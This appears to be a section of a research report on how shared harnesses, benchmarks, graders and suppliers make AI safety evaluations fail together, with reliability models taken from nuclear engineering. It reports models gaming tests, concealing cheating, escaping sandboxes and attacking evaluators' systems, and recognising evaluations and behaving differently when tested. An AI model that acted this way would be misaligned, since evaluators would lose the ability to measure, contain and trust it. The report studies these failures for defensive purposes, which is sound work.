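Inspect, AISI's open-source harness, is probably the most widely shared evaluation software on the public record. Apollo announced in November 2024 that it was adopting Inspect. METR moved its time-horizon tests to Inspect from its own harness, Vivaria, as described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). So AISI, Apollo and METR, which look separate in the table above, run at least some of their tests on the same software.

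Labs also use Inspect. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that one developer used it to run its own hacking tests, with two public test sets, CyBench and WMDP.

Inspect is only the framework, and the ready-made tests are in a separate collection, inspect_evals. AISI created the collection with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how Arcadia Impact's staff maintain it. At the time of the paper, the collection held more than 70 tests, including CyBench, and AISI paid for the maintenance.

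Volunteers do much of the work of adapting published tests to Inspect. They join for five weeks at a time, in groups of five to ten engineers under one project manager. Before accepting a test, the maintainers run leading models on part of it and check that the scores are within 5% of the original version's. To limit the cost of running models, contributors often use a random sample, capped at $100 or 10–20% of the data. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can miss rare but important cases.

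They also warn that central collections could become "single points of failure", and that an error in one could spread to everyone who uses it. Comparing an adapted test with the original guards against mistakes in the adaptation, but a faithful copy will still have any flaws that were in the original.

An evaluator can use Inspect without using any of these tests. AISI, for instance, writes many of its own tasks. Two evaluators that both use Inspect therefore share software, but they may not give models the same tasks.

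Labs also sometimes run the same test with separate harnesses. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on the same benchmark. If ExploitBench leaves out an important kind of attack, both labs' results will miss it, whichever harness they used.

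| Harness or test set | Who made or maintains it | Known users |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect (harness) | AISI | AISI, METR, Apollo Research, one developer's hacking tests |
| inspect_evals (test collection) | AISI, Arcadia Impact, Vector Institute | Intended for researchers, analysts and labs' internal teams |
| Irregular's evaluation platform | Irregular | Irregular, in tests for several labs |
| ExploitBench (test set with its own harness) | Lee and Brumley | Anthropic, OpenAI |
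| ExploitGym (test set) | UC Berkeley, with partners including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Anthropic |
| RE-Bench (test set) | METR | METR, one developer's internal tests |

RE-Bench tests a model's ability to do AI research. An earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's comparison shows a developer using it for internal tests. If METR then tests that developer's model with RE-Bench, the developer's internal results and METR's external results come from the same tasks.

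Sandbox software also belongs in the table, but too little information is public to fill in a row. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a vulnerability in a partner's sandbox and read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. Any other evaluator running the same sandbox software would have had the same vulnerability, so knowing which software it was matters more to them than the rating.

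### Clouds, package registries and data contractors

Outside evaluators normally send requests to a model over the internet through the lab's API. Anthropic runs its internal tests on its own infrastructure and gives outside testers API access. An API failure could therefore stop several outside tests of Claude at once while the internal ones continued. Eligible outside tests also use a setting that prevents Anthropic from storing their content. This protects the evaluator's secret tasks, but it leaves Anthropic without its own transcripts to search if something goes wrong.

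Much less is public about the computers that host the tests. OpenAI sells access to GPT-6 Astra through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds as well as its own API, but that doesn't show where anyone evaluates the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps a copy of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* on Amazon's storage service in London, which is equally weak evidence of where it runs its sandboxes.

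One cloud failure shows how such a dependency could disrupt AI companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, US Pacific time, two automated processes at Amazon Web Services (AWS) interfered with each other while updating the internet address of DynamoDB, a widely used database service, and left it without an address in AWS's Northern Virginia region. According to Amazon's review, the database was unreachable for nearly three hours, and customers had trouble starting new virtual machines until the following afternoon. The AI search engine Perplexity went down, and its chief executive blamed AWS.

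The trouble starting new machines would probably have affected evaluators more than the loss of the database, because a large test may start a fresh sandbox for every run. Nobody is publicly known to have lost a safety evaluation to this outage. If one had been running there, the evaluator would probably have noticed and repeated it, which would have used up some of the short time before a release.

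Tests also depend on public download sites. AISI distributes Inspect through PyPI, the Python package registry, and some tests in inspect_evals fetch their data from Hugging Face. In 2026, models being tested published malicious software on PyPI and broke into Hugging Face.

Human attackers had used PyPI in the same way. On 24 March 2026 they uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that lets a program use models from many AI companies through one interface. The code stole passwords and access keys from computers that installed it. PyPI removed both versions the same day, but Mercor, which recruits specialists to produce training data for labs including OpenAI and Anthropic, confirmed it was among the victims. *Wired* reported in April that Meta had paused its work with Mercor and that OpenAI was investigating whether the breach had exposed its training data.

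Here the fault spread from a package to a contractor, and then from the contractor to the labs. No evaluation result is known to have changed, but some could have, because contractors of this kind sometimes help with safety testing. Anthropic uses outside platforms to find workers for safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and does not name the platforms in its system card. A breach at such a platform could reveal test questions to people who want to train a model to pass the tests.

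An evaluator would notice a cloud outage within minutes but might miss stolen credentials or leaked tasks, because every test may still run normally.

### Finding the coupling factors

A list of shared suppliers is only the beginning, because most shared components are harmless most of the time. Two evaluators may both use the same email provider without any effect on their results. To find the components that matter, an analyst can work through a pair of checks in four steps:

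1. Choose the failure of concern, such as both tests missing the same danger.
2. List everything each test needs, from the version of the model to the person who signs off the result.
3. Mark the components that both tests use, and name the coupling factor for each.
4. Draw a fault tree that shows how faults in those components could cause the chosen failure.

The coupling factor is usually one of five things. Two tests can share *software*, as METR's and AISI's do with Inspect, or *staff*, when the same people design or review both. They can share a *configuration*, as the labs' tests did in Irregular's environment, or a *specification*, meaning the same tasks or definition of success, as with ExploitBench. They can also share *timing*, as in the late testing that Apollo Research criticises, where every evaluator sees only the final version of the model.

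Suppose two evaluators, A and B, test the same new model for dangerous hacking skill. They have different owners and write their own tasks, but both use the Inspect harness, rent computers from the same cloud region and test in the same week. The pair is invented because, although AISI and Irregular both do this testing for OpenAI, Irregular has its own platform.

| Component | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Coupling factor |
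|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Version supplied by the lab | Same version | Configuration |
| Harness | Inspect | Inspect | Software |
| Cloud | Region 1 | Region 1 | Configuration |
| Date | Week before release | Week before release | Timing |
| Tasks | Own, private | Own, private | None known |
| Grader | Program that checks for the flag | AI model, then a human | None known |
| Sandbox settings | Written by A's staff | Written by B's staff | None known |

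The failure of concern is that both tests pass a dangerous model. In the fault tree, this outcome is at the top and its possible causes are below. An OR gate means any one of the causes beneath it is enough, while an AND gate requires all of them.

```
Both tests miss the model's dangerous hacking skill
└── OR
    ├── S1: the lab supplies a version weaker than the one it will release
    ├── S2: a harness bug stops runs before the model can finish
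    ├── S3: the cloud is slow, and both tests count timeouts as failures
    └── AND
        ├── A: evaluator A misses for a reason of its own
        └── B: evaluator B misses for a reason of its own
```

The same tree can be written as

both miss = S1 or S2 or S3 or (A and B).

A minimal cut set is a combination of faults that is just enough to produce the top outcome. This tree has four, and three of them contain a single fault. Someone who looked only at the evaluators' names would see just the last branch and wrongly conclude that the outcome requires two faults.

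The timing makes S1 more likely to matter, though it doesn't have its own branch. If the lab is still changing the model in the final week, both evaluators may receive an unfinished version. If B tested a month earlier, it might receive a different version with different faults.

A complete cloud outage isn't in the tree either, because a test that never ran doesn't count as a miss. The cloud causes a miss only if it makes the model look worse without anyone noticing, as in S3. The analyst would draw a separate tree for the outcome "neither test finishes before release", with the outage near the top. A third tree, for containment failures, would mainly cover the sandbox's network settings.

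Differences in version or settings can remove a branch. Suppose a bug entered Inspect in May. If A was still using the April version, S2 would affect only B, even though the map correctly shows that both use Inspect. The same is true if A sets its own time limits and B relies on the default. An analyst should therefore ask about versions and settings before treating a shared name as a shared fault.

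The tree also shows how much a proposed change would achieve. Moving B to another harness would remove S2 but leave S1 and S3. Hiring a third evaluator that also used Inspect and ran in the same cloud in the same week would make the last branch less likely but would not affect the other three.

### What outsiders cannot see

The public documents give the least detail where a fault tree needs it most, including on contracts. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's outside testers work under confidentiality agreements before release and need its approval to publish findings from that period. OpenAI also has the final say on which of their findings go into its system cards, so a reader who sees two favourable results there can't tell what either evaluator would have added.

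Subcontractors are even harder to identify. A lab may name its evaluator, but the evaluator may rent its sandboxes from one company and hire its human graders through another. Anthropic requires suppliers that handle its data to undergo independent security audits and to hold their own suppliers to equivalent standards. Such rules may make a breach less likely, but the public can't tell from them whether two evaluators use the same supplier.

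Sometimes even the evaluators lack the information. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that AISI could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5. As with S1 in the example, a test of one configuration may not apply to the one customers receive. In the Irregular case, the lab and the vendor both misunderstood their own set-up, so a map based on their documents would have wrongly shown a sealed network.

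It is also unclear how often outside evaluations change what labs do. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of 179 findings that it judged to be significant risks, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. Labs may have fixed some of these problems without crediting the evaluator, but even an independent test provides no protection if the lab ignores its findings.

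These gaps mostly make a map understate sharing, because an undisclosed supplier looks like a separate one. It is safer to mark such a component "unknown" and draw the tree twice, once with the component shared and once with it separate. If both trees have the same single-fault causes, the missing information doesn't matter much. If they differ, the analyst knows to ask the lab about that component.

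## How errors in shared harnesses, test sets and graders go unnoticed

Even someone with a complete dependency map may not notice when a shared component gives wrong results. A measurement error, unlike an outage or a break-in, leaves only a score, which usually looks plausible. If a harness lowers every model's score by ten points, a lab that expected about 50% and got 43% has little reason to investigate.

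Comparing results with other labs doesn't help if they all used the same tool. Each lab's score has three parts:

score = true success rate + shared error + chance variation.

Averaging over more runs reduces the chance variation in a score. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a coding benchmark and found that a score based on one run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points by chance alone. Averaging does not remove an error in a shared harness, test set or grader, because the error is present in every run. If the error affects two labs' models equally, it also cancels out when someone compares their scores, so the ranking can be right even though both scores are wrong.

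In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents. They repaired the tasks and retested 19 agents. Some scores moved by up to 12 points, but the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.958. The faulty version was good enough for choosing a coding model, but it would have been much less reliable for checking whether a model had crossed a fixed danger threshold, which is how labs use many safety tests.

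Much of the evidence on measurement errors comes from coding benchmarks like this one, because outsiders can inspect the tasks. These errors still matter for safety because, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, coding results inform the company's deployment and safety decisions.

### Tasks that no model can solve

When a task is broken, the harness records the failure as the model's, so every lab that runs the same version loses the same points. Many tasks work when their designers release them and break later. Buchanan and colleagues found that in 12 of the 28 faulty Terminal-Bench tasks, something outside the task had changed, such as a software package, a website or an online service. In others, the memory or time limit was so tight that even the designers' solution could hit it.

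A configuration error in a test can lead to a containment failure as well as a faulty measurement. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking test that its staff had accidentally made unsolvable. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

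### Answer keys and tests that reject correct work

In a typical coding benchmark, the model reads a description of a bug and submits a code change, which the scorer checks with tests the model can't see. The scoring goes wrong when those tests require something the description leaves out. In one task from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real software bugs, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a model that fixes the bug with a differently named function fails.

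OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. This means at least 16% of the whole benchmark was seriously flawed.

Answer keys can be too strict. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the grader marked correct answers wrong on eight tasks, in some cases because of tiny rounding differences. Correcting these grading errors and removing a task whose data was no longer online raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%.

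Tests can also check too little and let incomplete work pass. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken. Human reviewers thought weak tests were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. If a test of dangerous ability had the same faults, overly strict scoring would miss abilities a model has, and overly lax scoring would report abilities it lacks.

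### Leaked answers

A model can also give the right answer because it saw the answer in training. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from public software projects, which many labs use as training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. For certain tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem statement. Gemini could reproduce the fix, including the line numbers, from a task's identification number alone.

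The same leak affected all three models, though they came from different labs. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, about 6% of the benchmark, that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If several labs' scores rise together on a test like this, the improvement may partly reflect overlap in their training data.

Answers can leak from the test environment too. CAISI, the US government's evaluator, discovered that it had left the flag for one CyBench hacking task in a configuration file, where agents had found it.

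### Passing by cheating

In late 2025, CAISI published the results of searching its old evaluation logs for cheating. It had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it built an AI review tool on Inspect and had people check the successful cases. CAISI distinguishes finding a solution that the test should have kept out of reach from satisfying the scorer without doing the task.

The search found that GPT-5 looked up the answer online in three cases on CyBench, and o3 did so in one. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks with changes that would not have properly fixed the software. It removed checks from the code in some cases and wrote special rules for the test examples in others.

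CVE-Bench is the clearest case of a shared fault. A model has to exploit a specific known vulnerability, and the scorer checks for an effect on the target server, such as a crash. GPT-4o instead passed by sending the server random data until it stopped responding. CAISI found that several of the 15 tasks had similar loopholes, and that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had used them. One scoring mistake could therefore have inflated both labs' hacking results.

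CAISI considered successful cheating fairly rare on most of its benchmarks, but by the following summer it was making some results unusable. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the answer depended mostly on how it treated cheating:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
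| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Two evaluators could run the same tasks on the same model and get very different results if their rules about cheating differed. If they shared a rule, their results would agree even if the rule was wrong.

AISI found that every model it checked tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. Asking the models about it did not reliably reveal cheating, because they did not consistently admit to it. They described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and believes undetected cheating has not inflated them.

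A loophole affects some models' scores more than others'. Cursor, which makes AI coding software, reran a coding benchmark in a stricter harness that hid old versions of the code and blocked most internet access. Claude Opus 4.6's score changed by less than one point, but Opus 4.8 Max's changed by 9.1 points. A loophole may therefore make the ranking wrong too, because the models that exploit it most gain the most points.

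### Limits that hide ability

If a harness stops a run before the model can finish, the run usually counts as a failure. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, a general-purpose harness. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long for each task, most of the gap disappeared, and the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to five. The models had scored lower in Terminus-2 mostly because it was slower and they ran out of time.

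Extra time does not explain every difference in scores between harnesses. On CORE-Bench, before the grading corrections, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the benchmark's standard harness and 78% in Anthropic's Claude Code. The older Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points higher than Opus 4.5 in the standard harness. The CORE-Bench team was unsure why the choice of harness had these effects, but suggested that newer Claude models may be tuned to work with Claude Code. A lab that used only the standard harness would have concluded that Opus 4.5 was weaker than Opus 4.1.

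In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) cite a case in which a new harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate at exploiting one type of vulnerability from 5% to 71%. They argue that a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because a better method might always bring it out. A shared time limit is therefore especially risky when labs treat a low score as evidence of safety.

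Evaluators with separate harnesses may still share a limit on model access. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, outside testers often share one access point to a model and quickly reach its usage cap. Some have only days for work that used to take weeks.

The harness can affect which model answers a test question. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when Claude Fable 5's safeguards flagged a question in Claude Code, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead, and a separate log entry recorded the switch. Evaluators using the API got a refusal. An evaluator using Claude Code who didn't check the log could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

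### Graders that make the same mistake for everyone

When many tasks use the same grading program, one bug can affect all of them. Buchanan and colleagues reviewed 34 tasks from an early version of Harbor-Index, a collection that draws on 29 benchmarks. Two bugs in shared grading code affected 13 tasks. One grader ran the agent's program twice, and the other mishandled special characters. An AI-assisted audit had missed both bugs, which people found only by reviewing the tasks manually.

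AI graders can also make the same mistake, even when different companies built them. CAISI uses several AI reviewers to reduce the effect of any one reviewer's occasional mistakes. But its reviewers kept flagging legitimate solutions to hacking challenges as suspicious until CAISI gave them the intended solutions. Adding reviewers would not have solved this, because they would have lacked the same information.

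### Models that recognise the test

The errors described so far can occur even if a model doesn't know it is being tested, but many models can tell. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of transcripts from 413 tests and 333 real uses, and asked which were which. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than the older ones from the same company.

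Asking models directly whether they are being tested measures what they can recognise when prompted, and they may notice less on their own. It also doesn't separate the harness from the task. A model might recognise the layout of a common harness, or it might notice that real users don't ask for a hidden flag. The evidence that a shared format lets models recognise tests is therefore indirect. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) proposes running the model in the same software its real users have, which would remove clues from the harness but not from the task.

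Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model behaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they introduced reasoning about being evaluated. If models from several labs react this way to a familiar test format, each lab's behaviour tests will make its model look safer than it is, and the labs' agreement will be misleading.

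The size of this effect in current models is uncertain. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. So far the effects on its behaviour have been modest. Recognising a test could also lower or raise a model's score on ability tests, since the model might deliberately do badly or might look for the answer key.

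Counting how often models mention being tested may not show how often they notice it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, in Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned knowing about the test far less often than GPT-5.5 had. It may have noticed less often or just not said so.

### Three labs and one time limit

Suppose three labs test their models on the same 100 hacking tasks, using the same harness. Each lab has promised stronger safeguards if its model solves at least 50% of the tasks. The harness stops every run after an hour, which lowers each model's success rate by ten percentage points. The labs then repeat the test in a second harness with a much longer time limit.

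| Lab | Shared harness | Second harness | Does the second result change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46% | 56% | Yes, stronger safeguards needed |
| B | 43% | 53% | Yes, stronger safeguards needed |
| C | 31% | 41% | No |

With only the shared harness, all three labs would report that their models were below the threshold. A and B would both have missed a dangerous ability because of the time limit, and C would be right only because its model was well below the threshold. A regulator might mistake the three reports for independent evidence. The time limit changes the decision for any model with a true success rate of at least 50% but below 60%. The models rank the same in both harnesses, so comparing ranks would not reveal the error.

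Lab A might still dismiss the ten-point gap as luck. If it treats the two scores as results from unrelated sets of tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −4 to 24 points, which includes zero. But both harnesses ran the same tasks, so A can use the paired comparison that Abbas and colleagues describe. Suppose 12 tasks succeeded only in the second harness, two succeeded only in the first, and the other 86 had the same result in both. The average difference per task is then

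(12 − 2) / 100 = 0.10,

with a standard deviation of about 0.36. The standard error is 0.36 / √100 = 0.036, which gives an interval of about 3 to 17 points. Chance is now an unlikely explanation.

The comparison still doesn't show which harness is right, since the second one might have let the model look up answers. Lab A would need to read the transcripts of the 12 tasks. If the runs in the shared harness stopped at the one-hour limit, and the solutions in the second harness were legitimate, the limit was the problem, and Lab A could raise it and go back to using one harness.

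A second harness would not have revealed the problem if its designers had copied the one-hour limit. It also would not reveal faults in the tasks themselves. If ten tasks had the wrong flag in their answer key, both harnesses would reject correct answers, and the two scores would agree.

### More users, faster repairs?

A reasonable objection is that shared tools get more scrutiny because more people use them and can find their faults, and a single repair fixes the problem for all of them. A private harness might contain worse bugs that nobody ever discovers.

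Nicholas Carlini, an outside researcher, told the CORE-Bench team about problems with its harness and grading within about a week of the team publishing results for Opus 4.5. The team took three days to confirm them. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had over 50 open user reports of faulty tasks within months of its release. Version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, and Terminal-Bench's version numbers now indicate whether users need to rerun their tests, regrade old answers or do nothing.

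Openness can also expose mistakes in how an evaluator uses a tool. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that they ran it without. AI is making this kind of checking easier, and OpenAI says current models can find benchmark faults that previously took too much work to look for.

SWE-bench Verified contained broken tasks even though three experts had checked each task before its release in August 2024. The industry used the benchmark widely, but OpenAI did not publish its audit until 18 months later, and labs can release several models in that time. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after finding that about 30% of those tasks were broken too.

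Some faults are also hard to see until models improve. When the CORE-Bench team built the benchmark, the best agents scored around 20%, so it hardly mattered if the grader rejected an unusual correct answer. The problem became obvious only when Opus 4.5 started solving tasks in ways the team had not expected.

Scrutiny is even less likely to catch errors in tests of dangerous abilities. Evaluators keep many of these tasks private to stop the answers leaking, so few people can check them. Labs also have much less reason to ask whether a score is too low, because a low score may let them release a model with lighter safeguards. On a public leaderboard, by contrast, developers want high scores, so they have a reason to complain when a test rejects correct work, and their competitors have a reason to expose cheating.

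After users found several cases of cheating, Terminal-Bench began requiring transcripts of every successful run submitted to its leaderboard. This is reasonable when the main worry is an inflated score. To check whether a test has missed a dangerous ability, reviewers would most need transcripts of the failed runs.

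## Models for calculating the effect of a common cause

A lab that knows its checks share a harness or a grader still has to work out how much protection it has lost. Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s. They gave reactors several pumps for each vital job, so that another could take over if one broke down. If each of three pumps fails to start one time in a hundred, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But the same maintenance mistake or bad batch of parts could disable all three at once, so the true probability is much higher.

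Apostolakis noted in *The Effect of a Certain Class of Potential Common Mode Failures* (1975) that most analyses of backup systems at the time left out such failures. WASH-1400, a large US study of reactor risk from the same year, included them, but its numbers were controversial. Stott, Britton and colleagues, in *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, quote Joel Yellin, a critic at the RAND Corporation, who called the validity of the method behind these numbers "extremely weak".

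Karl Fleming, who worked on the safety of gas-cooled reactors at General Atomic, proposed a simpler model in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (1974), which he presented in April 1975. The paper introduced the beta factor, a single number that covers all the shared causes. Fleming and his colleague Hannaman later studied common-cause failures in reactor cooling in *Common-Cause Failure Considerations in Predicting HTGR Cooling System Reliability* (1976).

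In 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Electric Power Research Institute published NUREG/CR-4780, a guide to this and later methods. By then, dependent failures were major contributors to reactor incidents and accidents. The NRC attributed this partly to backup equipment, which had made accidents from single breakdowns rare. A successor guide, NUREG/CR-5485, followed in 1998.

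### The beta factor and stacked checks

Suppose a lab applies m stacked checks to an AI model, and each check misses a dangerous model with probability Q. The beta factor, β, divides this probability into two parts:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ.

The first part covers misses caused by something specific to one check, such as a mistake in its tasks. The second covers misses caused by something that affects every check, such as a bug in a shared grader.

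A dangerous model can pass all m checks in two ways. A shared cause can defeat all of them, with probability βQ, or each check can miss for a reason of its own. If those separate reasons are independent, their probabilities multiply, which gives

P(all miss) ≈ ((1 − β)Q)^m + βQ.

The result is approximate because adding the two terms double-counts the rare cases in which both events happen. It also understates the risk if some dangerous models are harder for every check to recognise.

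If three checks each miss a dangerous model with probability Q = 0.1 and β is zero, the model gets past all three with probability 0.001. If β is 0.1, meaning that a shared cause accounts for a tenth of each check's misses, the probability is 0.09³ + 0.01, or about 0.011, which is about eleven times as high. If β is 0.3, the probability is about 0.030.

| Number of checks | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 |
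|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 | 0.0303 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.0300 |

A fourth check cuts the risk by 90% if β is zero, but by only 6% if β is 0.1 and by 1% if β is 0.3. It helps only when the first three checks all miss for separate reasons, which is already very unlikely. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the βQ term, which does not depend on the number of checks. At β = 0.1, even a hundred checks would leave a risk of about 0.01, the same as two fully independent checks.

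Even a very small β matters when a safety case depends on many layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten layers of protection that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, and one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated. With β at 0.001, the beta formula gives a risk of about one in ten thousand, a million times the independent figure. Dung and Mai studied techniques for making AI models safe, not evaluations, and tentatively concluded that many of those techniques share ways of failing.

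The formula also shows how much a lab should lower its estimate of risk after a clean set of results. Suppose the lab thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous, and that its checks never raise a false alarm. After the model passes one check, the chance falls to 1.1%. After three passes, it falls to 0.011% if the checks are independent, 0.12% if β is 0.1, and 0.34% if β is 0.3. Three passes still greatly reduce the estimated risk when β is 0.3, but a lab that assumed independence would understate the remaining risk by a factor of 30.

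### Fixing shared and separate misses

β can be misleading as a measure of progress because it is a ratio. Take the three checks with β = 0.1, where each check has a 0.09 chance of missing for its own reasons and a 0.01 chance of missing for a shared one. If the lab halves the first figure for every check, by writing better tasks for example, the chance that all three miss barely changes, from 0.0107 to 0.0101. If it instead halves the shared part, the chance falls to 0.0057.

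The first improvement raises β from 0.1 to 0.18 even though the checks share no more faults than before. A comparison of two sets of checks should therefore include βQ, the probability of a shared miss, as well as β.

The effect of sharing also depends on how the lab uses the results. The calculations so far assume that one alarm is enough to stop a release. If the lab acts only when at least two of its three checks raise an alarm, a dangerous model gets through whenever any two miss. Stott and colleagues derive the standard formula for this arrangement:

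P(at least two of three miss) ≈ 3Q₁² + 3Q₂ + Q₃.

Here Q₁ is the probability that a particular check misses independently, Q₂ is the probability that a shared miss affects one particular pair, and Q₃ is the probability that a shared miss affects all three. With Q = 0.1, the result is 0.030 without sharing and 0.034 with β = 0.1. Sharing makes little difference here because waiting for a second alarm already removes most of the lab's protection.

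In the beta-factor model, a shared cause affects either every check or none, so Q₂ is always zero. This is often unrealistic. For example, a bug in Inspect could affect AISI, METR and Apollo Research but not Irregular.

### Alpha factors for partial sharing

Alpha factors account for common causes by recording how many components fail together. Mosleh and Siu first proposed them in 1987, according to O'Connor and Mosleh in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (2026), Ma, Zhang and colleagues describe the alpha-factor model as one of the two predominant models in risk assessments of US nuclear plants.

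For a group of m components, an analyst counts the failure events that involved exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. If nₖ is the number of events that involved exactly k components, then

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ).

The alpha factors always add up to one. Unlike a failure rate, they can be estimated without knowing how many times the components worked correctly.

The components can be labs as well as checks. In a hypothetical example, four labs each have a 5% chance per year of a failure in their outside testing. Of the 20 past events in the example's record, 17 affected one lab, two affected two labs, none affected three, and one affected all four. That makes 17 + 4 + 4 = 25 lab failures, or an average of 1.25 labs per event.

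If four labs each have a 5% chance of failing in a year, the expected total is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 lab failures per year. With an average of 1.25 labs per event, that is 0.2 / 1.25 = 0.16 events per year. Multiplying this rate by each alpha factor gives the expected frequency of each size of event.

| Labs affected | Events on record | Alpha factor | Expected events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.136 |
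| 2 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.008 |

The chance that one event hits all four labs in a given year is thus about 0.8%. There are six possible pairs of labs, so the chance of an event that hits one particular pair is 0.016 / 6, or about 0.27%.

The general formula from the NRC guides does the same calculation for a particular set of k components out of m:

Qₖ = [k / C(m−1, k−1)] × (αₖ / αₜ) × Q.

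In this formula, αₜ = α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ is the average number of components per event, which was 1.25 in the example. C(m−1, k−1) is the number of ways to choose the other k − 1 components from the remaining m − 1.

In the same record, eight of the 25 lab failures happened in events that also affected another lab, so the beta factor, β, is 8/25, or 0.32. Under the beta-factor model, the chance of a failure shared by all four labs is then 0.32 × 0.05 = 1.6%, twice the alpha-factor result. This estimate is too high because the model treats the two events that reached only two labs as if they had reached all four.

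### Counting the events correctly

More detailed formulas are useful only if analysts agree about what happened. In a European exercise that began in 1984, ten teams from eight countries analysed the same emergency water system at the Grohnde nuclear plant in West Germany. The NRC concluded that the choice between established formulas made little difference once everyone interpreted the data the same way. The greatest uncertainty came from collecting and interpreting the data.

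The four-lab example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an analyst records the event that affected all four labs as four separate events, much as someone might list the Irregular break-ins as four unrelated incidents. The number of lab failures is still 25, but the estimated chance that all four labs fail in the same year drops from 0.8% to about 0.005%, because separate failures would now have to coincide.

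Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and count a shared fault twice. The second volume of *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (Pickard, Lowe, and Garrick, 1988) defines common-cause failures as the dependent failures whose causes do not already appear in the fault tree. If an analyst has given Inspect bugs their own branch, as in the earlier two-evaluator example, β or the alpha factors should cover only the other shared causes.

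Separate branches are also the best way to represent sharing when some evaluators are known to share more than others. The alpha-factor formula assumes that every pair of components is equally likely to fail together, which is wrong if two particular evaluators use the same harness. Ma and colleagues similarly recommend that risk models for digital control systems in nuclear plants directly include the dependence created when one controller runs several pieces of equipment.

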